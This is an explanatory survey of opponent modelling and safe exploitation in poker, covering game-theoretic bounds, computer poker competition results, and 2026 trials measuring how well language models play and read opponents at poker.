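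Computing the response itself is easier to scale up. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2011) combined restricted Nash response with a form of CFR that samples parts of the game. The combined method learned faster than the standard method in small games. In heads-up limit hold'em, its responses won more from the opponents they targeted than equilibrium play did.

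Other researchers have added exploitation to subgame re-solving. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, introduced Safe Exploitation Search, which can move gradually from safe re-solving to a best response against a model. They proved an upper limit on its exploitability and a lower limit on its performance. If $\alpha$ is the weight on exploitation, the method adds at most

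$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha}$$

to the exploitability of the best strategy available in the re-solved parts of the game. Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the values used for re-solving, and $\tau$ is the largest relative difference between the opponent's estimated range and the equilibrium range.

The limit applies only while the denominator is positive. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\tau$ must be below 0.5, so no hand can be more than 1.5 times as likely as in equilibrium. With $\alpha=0.2$, a hand can be up to three times as likely. To keep the guarantee, a player must therefore be most cautious against opponents whose ranges are furthest from equilibrium, who are often the most profitable to exploit.

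Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, object that such strategies may not always be safe or increase profits. A program for a large game is exploitable even when it isn't trying to exploit anyone, so their standard, adaptation safety, requires only that exploiting an opponent does not make the program more exploitable than it would otherwise have been. They analyse theoretically how their search method, OX-Search, meets this standard even with an inaccurate opponent model. In their poker tests, it was less exploitable than earlier methods and won more from the opponents it targeted. Like Jeary and Turrini's replacement for the game value, adaptation safety gives a weak guarantee if the original strategy is weak.

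Programs that look only a few actions ahead normally estimate the rest of the hand using values that assume good play. If such a program stops its calculation on the flop, it can't plan for an opponent's excessive folding on the river, even if its model of that opponent includes it. In 2025 David Milec, Vojtěch Kovařík and Viliam Lisý studied how to adapt beyond this limit, in work that Li and Huang cite.

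These bounds all apply to two-player zero-sum games. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) suggests extending the restricted response to more players by assuming that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. The agent can compute a strategy this way, but with several opponents there is no game value against which to bound its losses.

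## How does the gain from modelling shrink as opponents improve?

Whether exploitation is worth the risk depends on how much there is to win. As an opponent improves, the most an agent can win from them falls, and their remaining mistakes take more hands to find. A modelling agent can therefore have almost nothing to gain from a strong opponent, even one who is still far from equilibrium.

### The ceiling

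The exploitability of a player 2 strategy $\tau$ is the most that player 1 can win against it beyond the game value. When players alternate seats, the two game values cancel, so *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) computes an agent's exploitability as the average of what a best response wins from it in each seat. Even an agent with a perfect model of its opponent cannot win more than this average.

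The exploitation gain is often smaller, because equilibrium play already collects part of the total:

$$\text{largest gain}=\text{exploitability}(\tau)-\big[u_1(\sigma_1^*,\tau)-v\big].$$

The bracketed term is the amount the opponent loses to equilibrium play through mistakes, and it is never negative. The gain from modelling equals the opponent's full exploitability only against opponents who lose nothing to an equilibrium strategy, such as the nit in Kuhn poker.

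A player who loses less to equilibrium play does not necessarily leave less for a modelling agent to gain. In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play already wins most of what can be won from the queen bettor, so the exploitation gain is only 0.051 chips a hand, compared with 0.250 against the nit.

### Playing badly less often

One simple kind of improvement is to play badly less often. Suppose that before each hand the opponent chooses an equilibrium strategy $\sigma_2^*$ with probability $1-w$ and a flawed strategy $\tau$ with probability $w$. Any fixed strategy $\sigma_1$ then wins

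$$(1-w)\,u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)+w\,u_1(\sigma_1,\tau),$$

which is a straight line when plotted against $w$. Equilibrium play follows one of these lines. The best response follows whichever line is highest at each $w$, so its winnings form a convex curve, one that can bend upwards but never downwards.

Subtracting the equilibrium line from this curve gives the largest possible gain, $G(w)$, which is also convex. It is zero at $w=0$, because nobody can win more than the game value from an equilibrium opponent. A convex curve that starts at zero never rises above the straight line to its endpoint, so

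$$G(w)\le w\,G(1).$$

An opponent who plays badly half as often offers at most half the gain.

In the river hand, the gain falls in proportion to $w$, the weight on a bettor who never bluffs in a mixture with an equilibrium bettor. The mixture averages $10-10w$ bluffs, and the caller's largest gain is $25w$ chips. The gain can also fall faster, as it does in Kuhn poker against the folder, who never bets or calls. In that example, the agent sits in the first seat and is compared with the equilibrium in which α = 0.

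| Share of hands played as the folder, w | Gain if exactly proportional | Largest actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.472 |
| 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.208 |
| 1/10 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 1/20 | 0.050 | 0.033 |

Against the pure folder, the agent bets every card. Betting a queen works only if the opponent folds enough kings, and an equilibrium opponent calls with every king. The bet averages $-\frac12+\frac32w$ chips and checking averages $-\frac13+\frac13w$, so the agent should stop betting queens once $w$ falls below 1/7. It should keep betting jacks at any $w$, because against an equilibrium opponent that bluff averages the same as checking. In any finite game, when $w$ is small enough, the only deviations still worth making are those that lose nothing against an equilibrium opponent.

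Real players do not usually improve along a straight line like this. They may fix one mistake completely and leave another untouched. The ceiling on the gain then falls, but the inequality does not show how fast the gain itself falls.

### Small deviations take longer to find

The agent also has to detect the deviation. The number of observations this takes is proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the gap between the opponent's frequency and the equilibrium frequency, under the same rule that gave 48 river spots for a bettor with five bluffs. Suppose a match contains 100 of these river spots, and the caller plays the equilibrium until it has enough observations, then folds to every bet. The table leaves out false alarms and late detections.

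| Bluffs, k | Gap in betting frequency (percentage points) | Gain available per spot | Spots needed | Average gain over the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 48 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 300 | 0 |

When the bettor goes from never bluffing to having five bluffs, the available gain halves, but the caller's actual gain falls by 70%. Playing more hands helps only slowly, because detecting a deviation half as large takes four times as many hands.

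An agent can act on weak evidence. After 50 spots, the caller could guess, folding from then on if the bettor has bet less than 75% of the time and calling otherwise. This guess is right 78% of the time against a bettor with eight bluffs and 65% of the time against one with nine. A wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, so the caller gains an average of 2.8 chips a spot against the bettor with eight bluffs and 0.8 against the one with nine. Halving the deviation cuts the gain by almost three quarters, because each right guess wins less and right guesses are less common. For small deviations, the average gain is roughly proportional to $d^2$.

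A cautious agent needs far more data than the river example suggests. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* estimates that an agent needs on the order of 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when the equilibrium frequency is 10%. The two-standard-error rule requires only 11. The paper's method needs more because it protects against false alarms and uses a 10-point margin, which leaves only eight percentage points to detect.

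### Opponents that trained for longer

Li and Huang also tested their confidence-scheduled agent on opponents at different stages of training. The game was a small version of Liar's Dice, in which each player rolls a three-sided die and keeps it hidden. The players take turns raising the bid on what the two dice show, until one challenges and both reveal their dice. The loser pays the winner one chip.

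The 12 opponents came from three separate runs of a form of CFR that samples parts of the game. Each run supplied four strategies, saved after 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 rounds of training. As training increased, the gain available to a best response fell from 0.48 chips a hand to 0.03.

In 800-hand matches, the agent gained an average of 0.0065 chips a hand over equilibrium play. It did better than the equilibrium against 11 of the 12 opponents and never did worse. Even if only one opponent could have been exploited for 0.48 chips a hand and the other 11 for 0.03, the maximum average gain would have been about 0.07, so the agent achieved at most about a tenth of the possible gain.

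Against 12 scripted opponents in the same game, the agent gained 0.181 chips a hand, 28 times as much. The maximum possible gain against them ranged from 0.03 to 0.67, so not all of them were easier targets in theory. But many had one consistent habit, such as challenging too rarely, while a half-trained strategy probably makes small errors throughout the game. After confirming a scripted player's deviation, the agent captured 67% to 100% of the maximum.

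Against the trained opponents, the agent lacked the evidence to move further from equilibrium. The exploitability of its strategies never went above about 0.0003 chips a hand, far below the 0.05 its risk limit allowed. Three other methods did no better, gaining between 0.0014 and 0.0057 chips a hand.

The trial supports the general prediction that modelling gains little against near-equilibrium opponents, but it does not measure how fast the gain falls as opponents improve. Li and Huang report a single average for all 12 opponents, not a separate gain for each stage of training.

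### Two ways to win a computer poker competition

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, offers a test against opponents that nobody designed for an experiment. Research groups and hobbyists entered programs, and each program played all the others. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* describes the competition's two scoring rules. Total bankroll ranked programs by the chips they won from the whole field. Instant run-off repeatedly eliminated the worst performer and recalculated the results without it until one program remained.

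A program could win the bankroll event by winning a lot from weak entrants. The run-off eliminated those entrants early, so the winner had to avoid losing to the strongest programs. Opponent modelling had to work quickly in either event. A match lasted 3,000 hands in 2011, and Card Player reports that in 2014 the organisers wiped the programs' memories before replaying each match with the cards swapped.

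The bankroll and run-off rules produced different winners in both heads-up games in 2010, according to the Computer Poker Research Group (2010) at the University of Alberta. In limit, PULPO won the bankroll event and Rockhopper won the run-off. In no-limit, Tartanian4 won the bankroll event and Hyperborean won the run-off. Alberta entered separate versions of Hyperborean for the two rules.

PULPO did not need to model its opponents. Johanson and colleagues explain that its pure strategy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, traded higher exploitability for better results against weak opponents. A bankroll win is therefore evidence that a program exploited weak play, but not that it learned to do so during the match.

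In each of 2016 and 2017, a single program won both no-limit events. Spice and Froelich report in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* that the 2016 winner was Baby Tartanian8. The organisers had to replay some run-off matches after a programming error repeated the same few deals. Their correction, *ACPC 2016*, put Slumbot second and Act1 third. Slumbot lost to the winner by only 12 mbb/hand, and Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17 mbb/hand.

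The 2017 winner was Intermission. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* gives the following figures for the leading programs, in mbb/hand.

| Program | Total bankroll | Run-off result | Run-off place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermission | 330 ± 11 | 0 | 1 |
| PokerBot5 | 327 ± 11 | −209 ± 11 | 5 |
| Feste | 305 ± 11 | −35 ± 9 | 2 |

PokerBot5 practically tied for first on bankroll but came fifth in the run-off. If the run-off figures mean the same as in 2016, it lost an average of 209 mbb/hand to the four programs that outlasted it. It would then have needed to win an average of close to 600 against the other eight to average 327 over the whole field. The results do not show whether PokerBot5 adapted to its opponents or used a fixed strategy that happened to suit the weak ones.

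### Where a modelling program's extra winnings came from

The 2011 limit bankroll event allows a more direct test. Calamari won with 276 mbb/hand, followed by Sartre with 270 and Hyperborean with 224. Bard and colleagues later found that their modelling program would have won in Hyperborean's place.

They also published new averages for the other 17 programs. Each of those programs had 17 opponents, and only one of its matches changed, so multiplying the change in its average by 17 gives how much better or worse the modelling program did against that program than Hyperborean had.

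| Opponents | Original averages (mbb/hand) | Modelling program's advantage over Hyperborean (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine programs that won overall | 147 to 276 | about −20 |
| Seven programs that lost overall | −541 to −31 | about +140 |
| TellBot, the weakest | −738 | about +765 |

All of the improvement came from matches against the losing programs, more than 40% of it from TellBot alone. Against the nine winning programs, the modelling program probably did slightly worse than the entry it replaced. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded and individual matches are noisy. Hyperborean was also not an exact equilibrium. Still, the results fit the pattern the theory predicts, and they come from full-sized limit hold'em against opponents the program had not prepared for.

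### A high rank does not mean low exploitability

The most that modelling can gain against a player falls as the player becomes less exploitable, but a program can climb the rankings without becoming less exploitable. Johanson and colleagues measured exploitability in limit hold'em, where an ordinary best-response calculation would have to visit $9.17\times10^{17}$ game states. At three billion states a second, that would take ten years. They reorganised the calculation to do most of the work once for all the hands a player might hold in the same public situation. It then took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

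The table compares the exploitability of programs from the 2010 competition with their results against Rockhopper, the run-off winner. All figures are in mbb/hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off version | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
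| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper won the run-off but was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean, which finished third. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/hand, although a best response would beat PULPO by 399 mbb/hand.

Playing more aggressively to punish weak opponents does not always raise exploitability. Polaris, which beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, included a strategy called Orange. Its developers computed Orange as an equilibrium of a modified game that paid the winner of each hand 7% extra. In the real game, Orange was exploitable for 227 mbb/hand, while the version without the bonus was exploitable for 235. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have hidden some of the errors introduced by simplifying the game.

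### Local best response

An exact calculation is not feasible for full-sized no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, the test that beat Slumbot and Act1 but lost to DeepStack. It works in five steps:

1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every pair of cards the opponent could hold.
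2. After each of the opponent's actions, multiply each pair's probability by the chance that the opponent's strategy takes that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with the true strategy, so the resulting range is exact.
3. When it is the test's turn, find its chance $p$ of winning if nobody bets again. With $P$ chips in the pot and $c$ to call, calling is worth $pP-(1-p)c$.
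4. For each possible raise of $b$ chips, find the chance $f$ that the opponent folds, and the chance $p'$ of beating the hands that do not fold. The raise is worth
$$fP+(1-f)\big[p'(P+b)-(1-p')(c+b)\big].$$
5. Choose the action with the highest value, or fold if none is positive.

In the river hand, step 3 gives $300p-100$ again, and the test finds the caller's best response. Over a whole hand, the test can do badly because it never plans beyond its next action. Lisý and Bowling show this with a player who always calls. The best response waits for the river and bets all 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely than not to be ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response wins only 34, because it goes all-in as soon as it is the favourite, often before the last cards are out. If it can't bet until the turn, it wins 49.

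The test plays a legal strategy, so it cannot win more than a best response would, and its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. The table combines results from Lisý and Bowling and from Moravčík and colleagues, in mbb/hand. In the last two columns, the test only checks or calls before the turn.

| Program | Fold and call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, from the turn | 56 bet sizes, from the turn |
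|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

The first four programs lose several times more than the 750 mbb/hand they would lose by folding every hand. They had nearly always prepared for pot-sized and all-in bets, so most of these losses come from treating different hands as the same. Act1 finished behind Slumbot in the 2016 competition but lost less in the test.

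Full Cards is a program that distinguishes every hand but prepares for only a few bet sizes, in a game with stacks of 100 big blinds. When the test used only those sizes, Full Cards beat it by 536 mbb/hand, yet a full best response using the same sizes would win 90 mbb/hand from Full Cards. When the test used other sizes, Full Cards lost heavily. Because a program can beat the test and still be exploitable, DeepStack's results do not prove that DeepStack is close to unexploitable.

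These results do not mean that a modelling agent could win thousands of mbb/hand from Slumbot, even if Slumbot's weaknesses are large. The test uses Slumbot's action probabilities with every possible hand, whereas an agent in a match would have to find the weaknesses by seeing one action at a time, often without ever seeing the cards. *CEO-Poker* (Yuanheng Li, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, describes a program that moves between equilibrium-style and exploitative play according to its model of the opponent. The program did not beat Slumbot, but it won substantially more from clearly flawed opponents than Slumbot did.

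### How far are people from equilibrium?

Researchers cannot compute a human player's exploitability exactly because they cannot query the person's full strategy. A player's loss to any one opponent is a lower bound, since a best response would win at least as much. The 11 professionals who finished their matches against DeepStack lost between 70 and about 1,000 mbb/hand, though the smallest loss could be due to chance. These figures also leave out mistakes in how often a player takes an action, such as bluffing too often, from which only a modelling agent would profit.

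Researchers can use hand histories to compare winning and losing players without measuring how far either group is from equilibrium. Frey, Williams and Albino (2016), in *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty*, analysed 1.75 million online hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. They compared players who made a profit, 10% to 15% of the total, with the worse half of those who lost money. They asked how well one could predict a player's bets from the player's own cards and the opponent's bets.

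They sorted bets into none, small and large, and hands into weak, strong and unseen. They then split the predictive information into four parts: what only the cards provide, what only the opponent's bets provide, what either provides, and what only the two together provide, called synergy. For example, if a player bets only with strong hands after a check and weak hands after a bet, and all the cases are equally common, neither the cards nor the opponent's action predicts anything alone, but together they predict every bet.

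The total information was about the same for winners and losers. Losers' bets depended more on the opponent's bets alone, while winners' bets contained more synergy. Frey and colleagues call the winners' reactions encrypted because an observer who can't see their cards can't fully reconstruct how they responded to a bet.

This could make strong players harder to model as well as less profitable to exploit. A simple statistic, such as how often someone raises after a bet, tells you less about a player whose decisions depend on cards that stay hidden. But the study did not test this with a modelling agent. It also found no clear differences between stakes with big blinds above 25 cents, so it does not show a steady change from good players to the very best.

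The researchers could see cards in only some hands, so part of the difference might come from which hands each group took to a showdown. One of them acknowledged in UConn Today's *Poker Has a ‘Tell’ About Strategic Thinkers* that real-world data like this can contain many confounding factors.

### What professionals do

Professionals combine equilibrium study with information about their opponents. Many practise with solvers, programs that compute an approximate equilibrium for a chosen situation. Knowing how often the equilibrium strategy takes an action also helps them spot opponents who deviate from it. Frey and colleagues, one of whom is a former professional, write that most online experts keep detailed records of their opponents' behaviour and sometimes buy records of hands they did not play.

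How far professionals should depart from equilibrium is largely a matter of opinion. Phil Galfond advises saving ruthless exploitation for weaker players. This is his judgement rather than a measured result, but it is consistent with the fact that weaker players offer a larger gain and take fewer hands to read.

Purchased hand records can let a player start exploiting an opponent sooner. If the river spot comes up once in 20 hands, a player using the two-standard-error rule needs about 24,000 hands to detect a bettor with nine bluffs instead of ten. Few opponents play that many hands against one person, but a database might contain them. The available gain is still only 2.5 chips each time the spot comes up, with 100 chips already in the pot, and the records are useful only if the bettor still plays the same way.

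## Do language models gain by reading their opponents at poker?

Professionals often study records of past hands before they face an opponent. A language model can use such records without special training, because a user can put every earlier hand into its prompt. Purpose-built agents such as AlphaExploitem have to learn in training how to use past hands.

Most language models play far from equilibrium, so a player who reads them well should be able to win a lot from them. Trials from 2026 found large differences in how well the models play, but none clearly showed a model winning more because it had read its opponent.

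### Ten models in Game Arena

The largest trial took place on a platform built by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose ten models in February 2026 and published the results in September. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, so each model played about 180,000. Both models started every hand with 100 big blinds. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each sequence of 100 hands twice, and the models swapped seats and cards the second time.

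To see how well the models adapt, the organisers gave each model the full text of all the earlier hands in its 100-hand episode. The text included both players' cards, even when a hand ended in a fold, which removed the main obstacle to learning an opponent's tendencies in ordinary poker. Poker professionals helped write the prompt, which told the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent's tendencies.

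The table gives win rates in bb/100. The last three columns show how often each model raised first in the dealer's seat, how often it folded to an opponent's first raise in the other seat, and how often it re-raised.

| Model | Win rate | 95% interval | Raises first | Folds to a raise | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
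| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

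GPT-5.2 was the only model with an advantage over every opponent, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each. GPT-5 mini lost more than the 75 big blinds per 100 hands it would have lost by folding every hand.

Grok 4 came third but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It ranked that high because of large wins over some of them, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini's losses added an average of 10.5 bb/100 to the other models' win rates. A player could climb this ranking by winning a lot from the weakest entrant, as in the total bankroll event of the old computer poker competition.

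### Did the models use the history?

An episode contains enough information for some useful reads. Gemini 3 Pro folds to 44% of opening raises, while several other models fold to about 22%. An opponent needs about 14 raises to distinguish these rates by the two-standard-error rule. A model that raises 85% of its hands in the dealer's seat would make that many raises in about 33 hands, leaving two thirds of the episode to profit from the read. Tendencies later in the hand are much harder to learn, because a river spot that came up once in 20 hands would appear only five times in an episode.

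The published results do not show whether any model made such reads. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not compare early hands with late ones or run the models without the history. Their figures for raising and folding combine all nine opponents, so they don't show whether a model changed its play from one opponent to the next. Grok 4 might have re-raised 57% of the time because it identified opponents who would fold, or it might have re-raised that often against everyone.

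Differences in basic play probably explain much of the ranking. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both raise nearly every hand from the dealer's seat, yet their win rates differ by 141 bb/100. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that decisions after the flop account for much of the variation between models. GPT-5 mini also did worse than a player who always folds. A failure to read opponents can't explain that result, because always folding requires no reads.

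Kaggle hosts the complete record of the hands, so other researchers could compare the start of each episode with the end. That comparison would show only which models adapt better than their opponents. Both sides have the history, and whatever one model gains the other loses, so the average change across all ten models must be zero, and no win rate would change if all the models learned equally well.

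A more direct test would hide the history from one model while its opponents keep theirs. Murgoci and colleagues tested AlphaExploitem in a similar way. GPT-5.2's win rate has a margin of error of about ±7 bb/100, so repeating its 180,000 hands without the history would measure the difference in win rate to within about ±10 bb/100.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a sample hand whose text includes both models' names. If every hand included them, a model could have guessed how its opponent would play before seeing any action.

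### Notebooks and scores in Poker Arena

In *Poker Arena*, a smaller trial from June 2026, Singla, Garg and Singh tried to measure memory and adaptation directly. They seated seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands each. After each hand, a model could rewrite a private notebook of up to 16,000 characters. Before each decision, it received the notebook and some statistics on every player, such as how often they entered a pot. Aliases replaced the models' names so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge of its rivals.

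Claude Opus 4.6 won the most, 15,730 chips, with a 95% interval of 6,720 to 26,351. Kimi K2 lost 12,558 chips, and the results in the middle were too close to rank.

In one hand, Claude held an ace and a queen and re-raised Grok 4, partly because its notes described Grok as a player who folds to re-raises. Grok folded, and Claude won the pot from GPT-5.4, which had gone all-in. Claude won 3,475 chips in that session, more than a fifth of its total for the trial. But the read only got Grok out of the hand. Claude still had to win a showdown against GPT-5.4, and one hand is little evidence of whether such reads win chips on average.

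Singla and colleagues also gave each model a score for opponent reading. Half of it measures how much the model's mix of actions varies with which opponents are still in the hand. The other half comes from a panel of language models, which graded how specific the model's written reads were. Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.46 out of 1, and finished second on chips. The score doesn't measure whether the reads were correct or profitable. A model's mix of actions can also vary by chance, because the method requires only 20 observed actions per opponent.

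The adaptability score depends partly on how much a model's style changes from one block of five hands to the next. But the blinds also went up every five hands, and a sensible player adjusts to higher blinds even without learning anything about the opponents. The score also barely distinguished the models, since all seven were within 0.024 of each other.

The most relevant part of the trial compared sessions in which the models started with notes from an earlier tournament to sessions in which they started with an empty notebook. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi each played ten 10-hand sessions under both conditions. The average difference was 115 chips a session for GPT-5.4, 109 for Kimi and 43 for Claude, and none was statistically significant. Even the direction of the differences is uncertain, because Singla and colleagues label the two conditions in opposite ways in different parts of the paper.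 Depending on which labelling is correct, the notes either helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two models or did the reverse.

### Against opponents with little to read

Matches against a near-equilibrium program give a better measure of basic play, because a model can gain almost nothing by reading such an opponent. Provost and colleagues used GTO Wizard AI, a poker training company's program that computes its strategy during play and doesn't adapt to individual opponents. Each model played 5,000 hands with stacks of 200 big blinds and saw only the current hand. AIVAT removed much of the luck from the results.

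In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) then tested whether expert advice could help language models against the same program. Their system uses fixed rules to classify each situation by the shared cards, the strength of the model's hand and the betting so far. It adds only the relevant advice to the prompt and rules out actions that the experts consider unreasonable. The model then chooses from the remaining actions. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand, but the system learns nothing about the particular opponent.

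The table gives losses to GTO Wizard AI in bb/100.

| Player | Date of score | Loss without PokerSkill | Loss with PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | March 2026 | 16.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 17.8 | |
| Slumbot | 2022 | 19.4 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March and May 2026 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 22.3 | |
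| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 30.1 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 30.8 | |
| Grok 4 | March 2026 | 60.0 | |
| Folds every hand | March 2026 | 64.6 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2026 | 136.2 | |

Without any help, the best models lose about as much as Slumbot does, the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. GPT-5.3's loss is also close to the 14.7 bb/100 that four specialists lost to Libratus, though GPT-5.3 played a different program. GPT-4, released less than three years before GPT-5.3, lost more than eight times as much. With progress this fast, scores from early 2026 may understate what later models can do.

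PokerSkill cut the losses of three models by 49% to 61%, and none of the improvement came from reading an opponent. Roughly half or more of the models' losses therefore came from mistakes that better general advice could fix. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is the least certain, with a margin of ±6.4 on its improved score.

Grok 4's result is the most surprising. It came third in Game Arena, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but against GTO Wizard AI it lost nearly three times as much as Claude and did about as badly as a player who always folds. The two trials used different prompts and stack sizes, which may account for part of the change. An aggressive style that wins a lot from weak opponents and loses to strong ones could also explain it. Grok 4 could also have read its opponents well in Game Arena and lost that advantage against GTO Wizard AI, where it had no past hands to read and little to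 gain from reading them.

A model can also beat a weak opponent without adapting to it. In February 2026, Dai, Lin and colleagues tested eight older models in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* All eight lost to an equilibrium program at Leduc, by 8 to 114 chips over 100 games. GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two programs that had learned by trial and error, and GPT-4o won 34 and 53 from them. Dai and colleagues conclude that large enough models can exploit opponents who don't play an equilibrium.

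However, the models based their actions on the record of the current game, so these wins do not show that they learned their opponents' tendencies. An equilibrium strategy also wins chips from weak players. The samples are also small. In limit hold'em, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 100 chips over 100 games at these stakes, and the largest win by any model was 111 chips. Playing each deal from both sides would have reduced the noise somewhat.

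### Where the losses arise

Some losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misreads about 2% of its own hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain part but not all of the gap to GTO Wizard AI. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours on the board, but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair.

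Other losses seem to come from how the models choose an action. Provost and colleagues found that the models try to find the best play for the hand they hold, without considering the other hands they could have in the same situation. When GPT-5.3 faces an opening raise, for example, it re-raises with only its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold to the re-raise. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust in this way, so an opponent who did could win more than the benchmark scores suggest.

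A model's action sometimes contradicts its own reasoning, which Dai and colleagues call the "knowing-doing gap". In one case, the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that it should fold, but then raised. Another language model graded how well actions matched reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores were between 1.53 and 1.88, so outright contradictions were probably not the main problem. Factual errors were much worse in the smallest model, which scored 0.18 for accuracy in Leduc.

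These grades depend on a model's written explanation, which may not reflect how it made the decision. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) used a stricter test in *Instrumenting Failure*, published in November. They had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play Kuhn poker, Leduc and three other games. At every decision, they asked the model for an action, then asked separately how likely the opponent was to hold each possible card. The second request did not include the chosen action.

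Kingston and colleagues scored the answers against the correct probabilities for an opponent who plays an equilibrium. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Suppose a Kuhn player with the queen faces a bet. An equilibrium opponent holds the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4. A model that ignores the bet and gives each card a probability of 1/2 has an error of 0.25.

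Without any memory of past hands, the three models had average errors between 0.250 and 0.288 across the five games. An agent that never updated its starting probabilities would have done better, with average errors between 0.17 and 0.23 in the same tests. But a correct estimate sometimes counts as an error. If the opponent bets every card, the jack and the king are equally likely after a bet, yet this answer is scored as an error of 0.25.

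Kingston and colleagues also tested whether each action was a best response to the belief the model had stated, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the hand. The table gives the results for the two poker games. The "chance" column shows how often a random action would have passed this test. The last column shows how often the model's action had an equilibrium value within 0.01 chips of the best action's.

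| Game | Model | Fits stated belief | Chance | Nearly as good as the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Qwen2.5-14B | 63% | 50% | 78% |
| Kuhn | OLMo-2-13B | 52% | 50% | 83% |
| Kuhn | Mistral-Nemo | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| Leduc | Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 47% | 88% |
| Leduc | OLMo-2-13B | 58% | 46% | 83% |
| Leduc | Mistral-Nemo | 55% | 48% | 88% |

The models often chose a good action that did not follow from their stated belief. The test in the last column is lenient. OLMo passed it 83% of the time in Kuhn poker, even though its card never affected its action in a given seat with the same choices available. With an earlier version of the prompt, OLMo did respond to its card at most decisions, so this behaviour can change with the prompt.

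The weak link between beliefs and actions would limit what a model could gain from reading its opponent, because even a correct estimate of the opponent's cards helps little if the model doesn't use it to choose an action. Some of the mismatch may arise because the question about beliefs told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent, while the request for an action didn't describe the opponent at all. The models are also much smaller than the ones in Game Arena, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

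Kingston and colleagues then gave the models a running summary of earlier hands and, in some runs, a transcript of recent hands. This changed how the models played, and in most cases they repeated the same action less often. But 30 tests checked whether a model moved closer to a best response over the match, and all were inconclusive. With the transcript, the average error in stated beliefs rose from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen, from 0.28 to 0.34 for OLMo and from 0.29 to 0.36 for Mistral.

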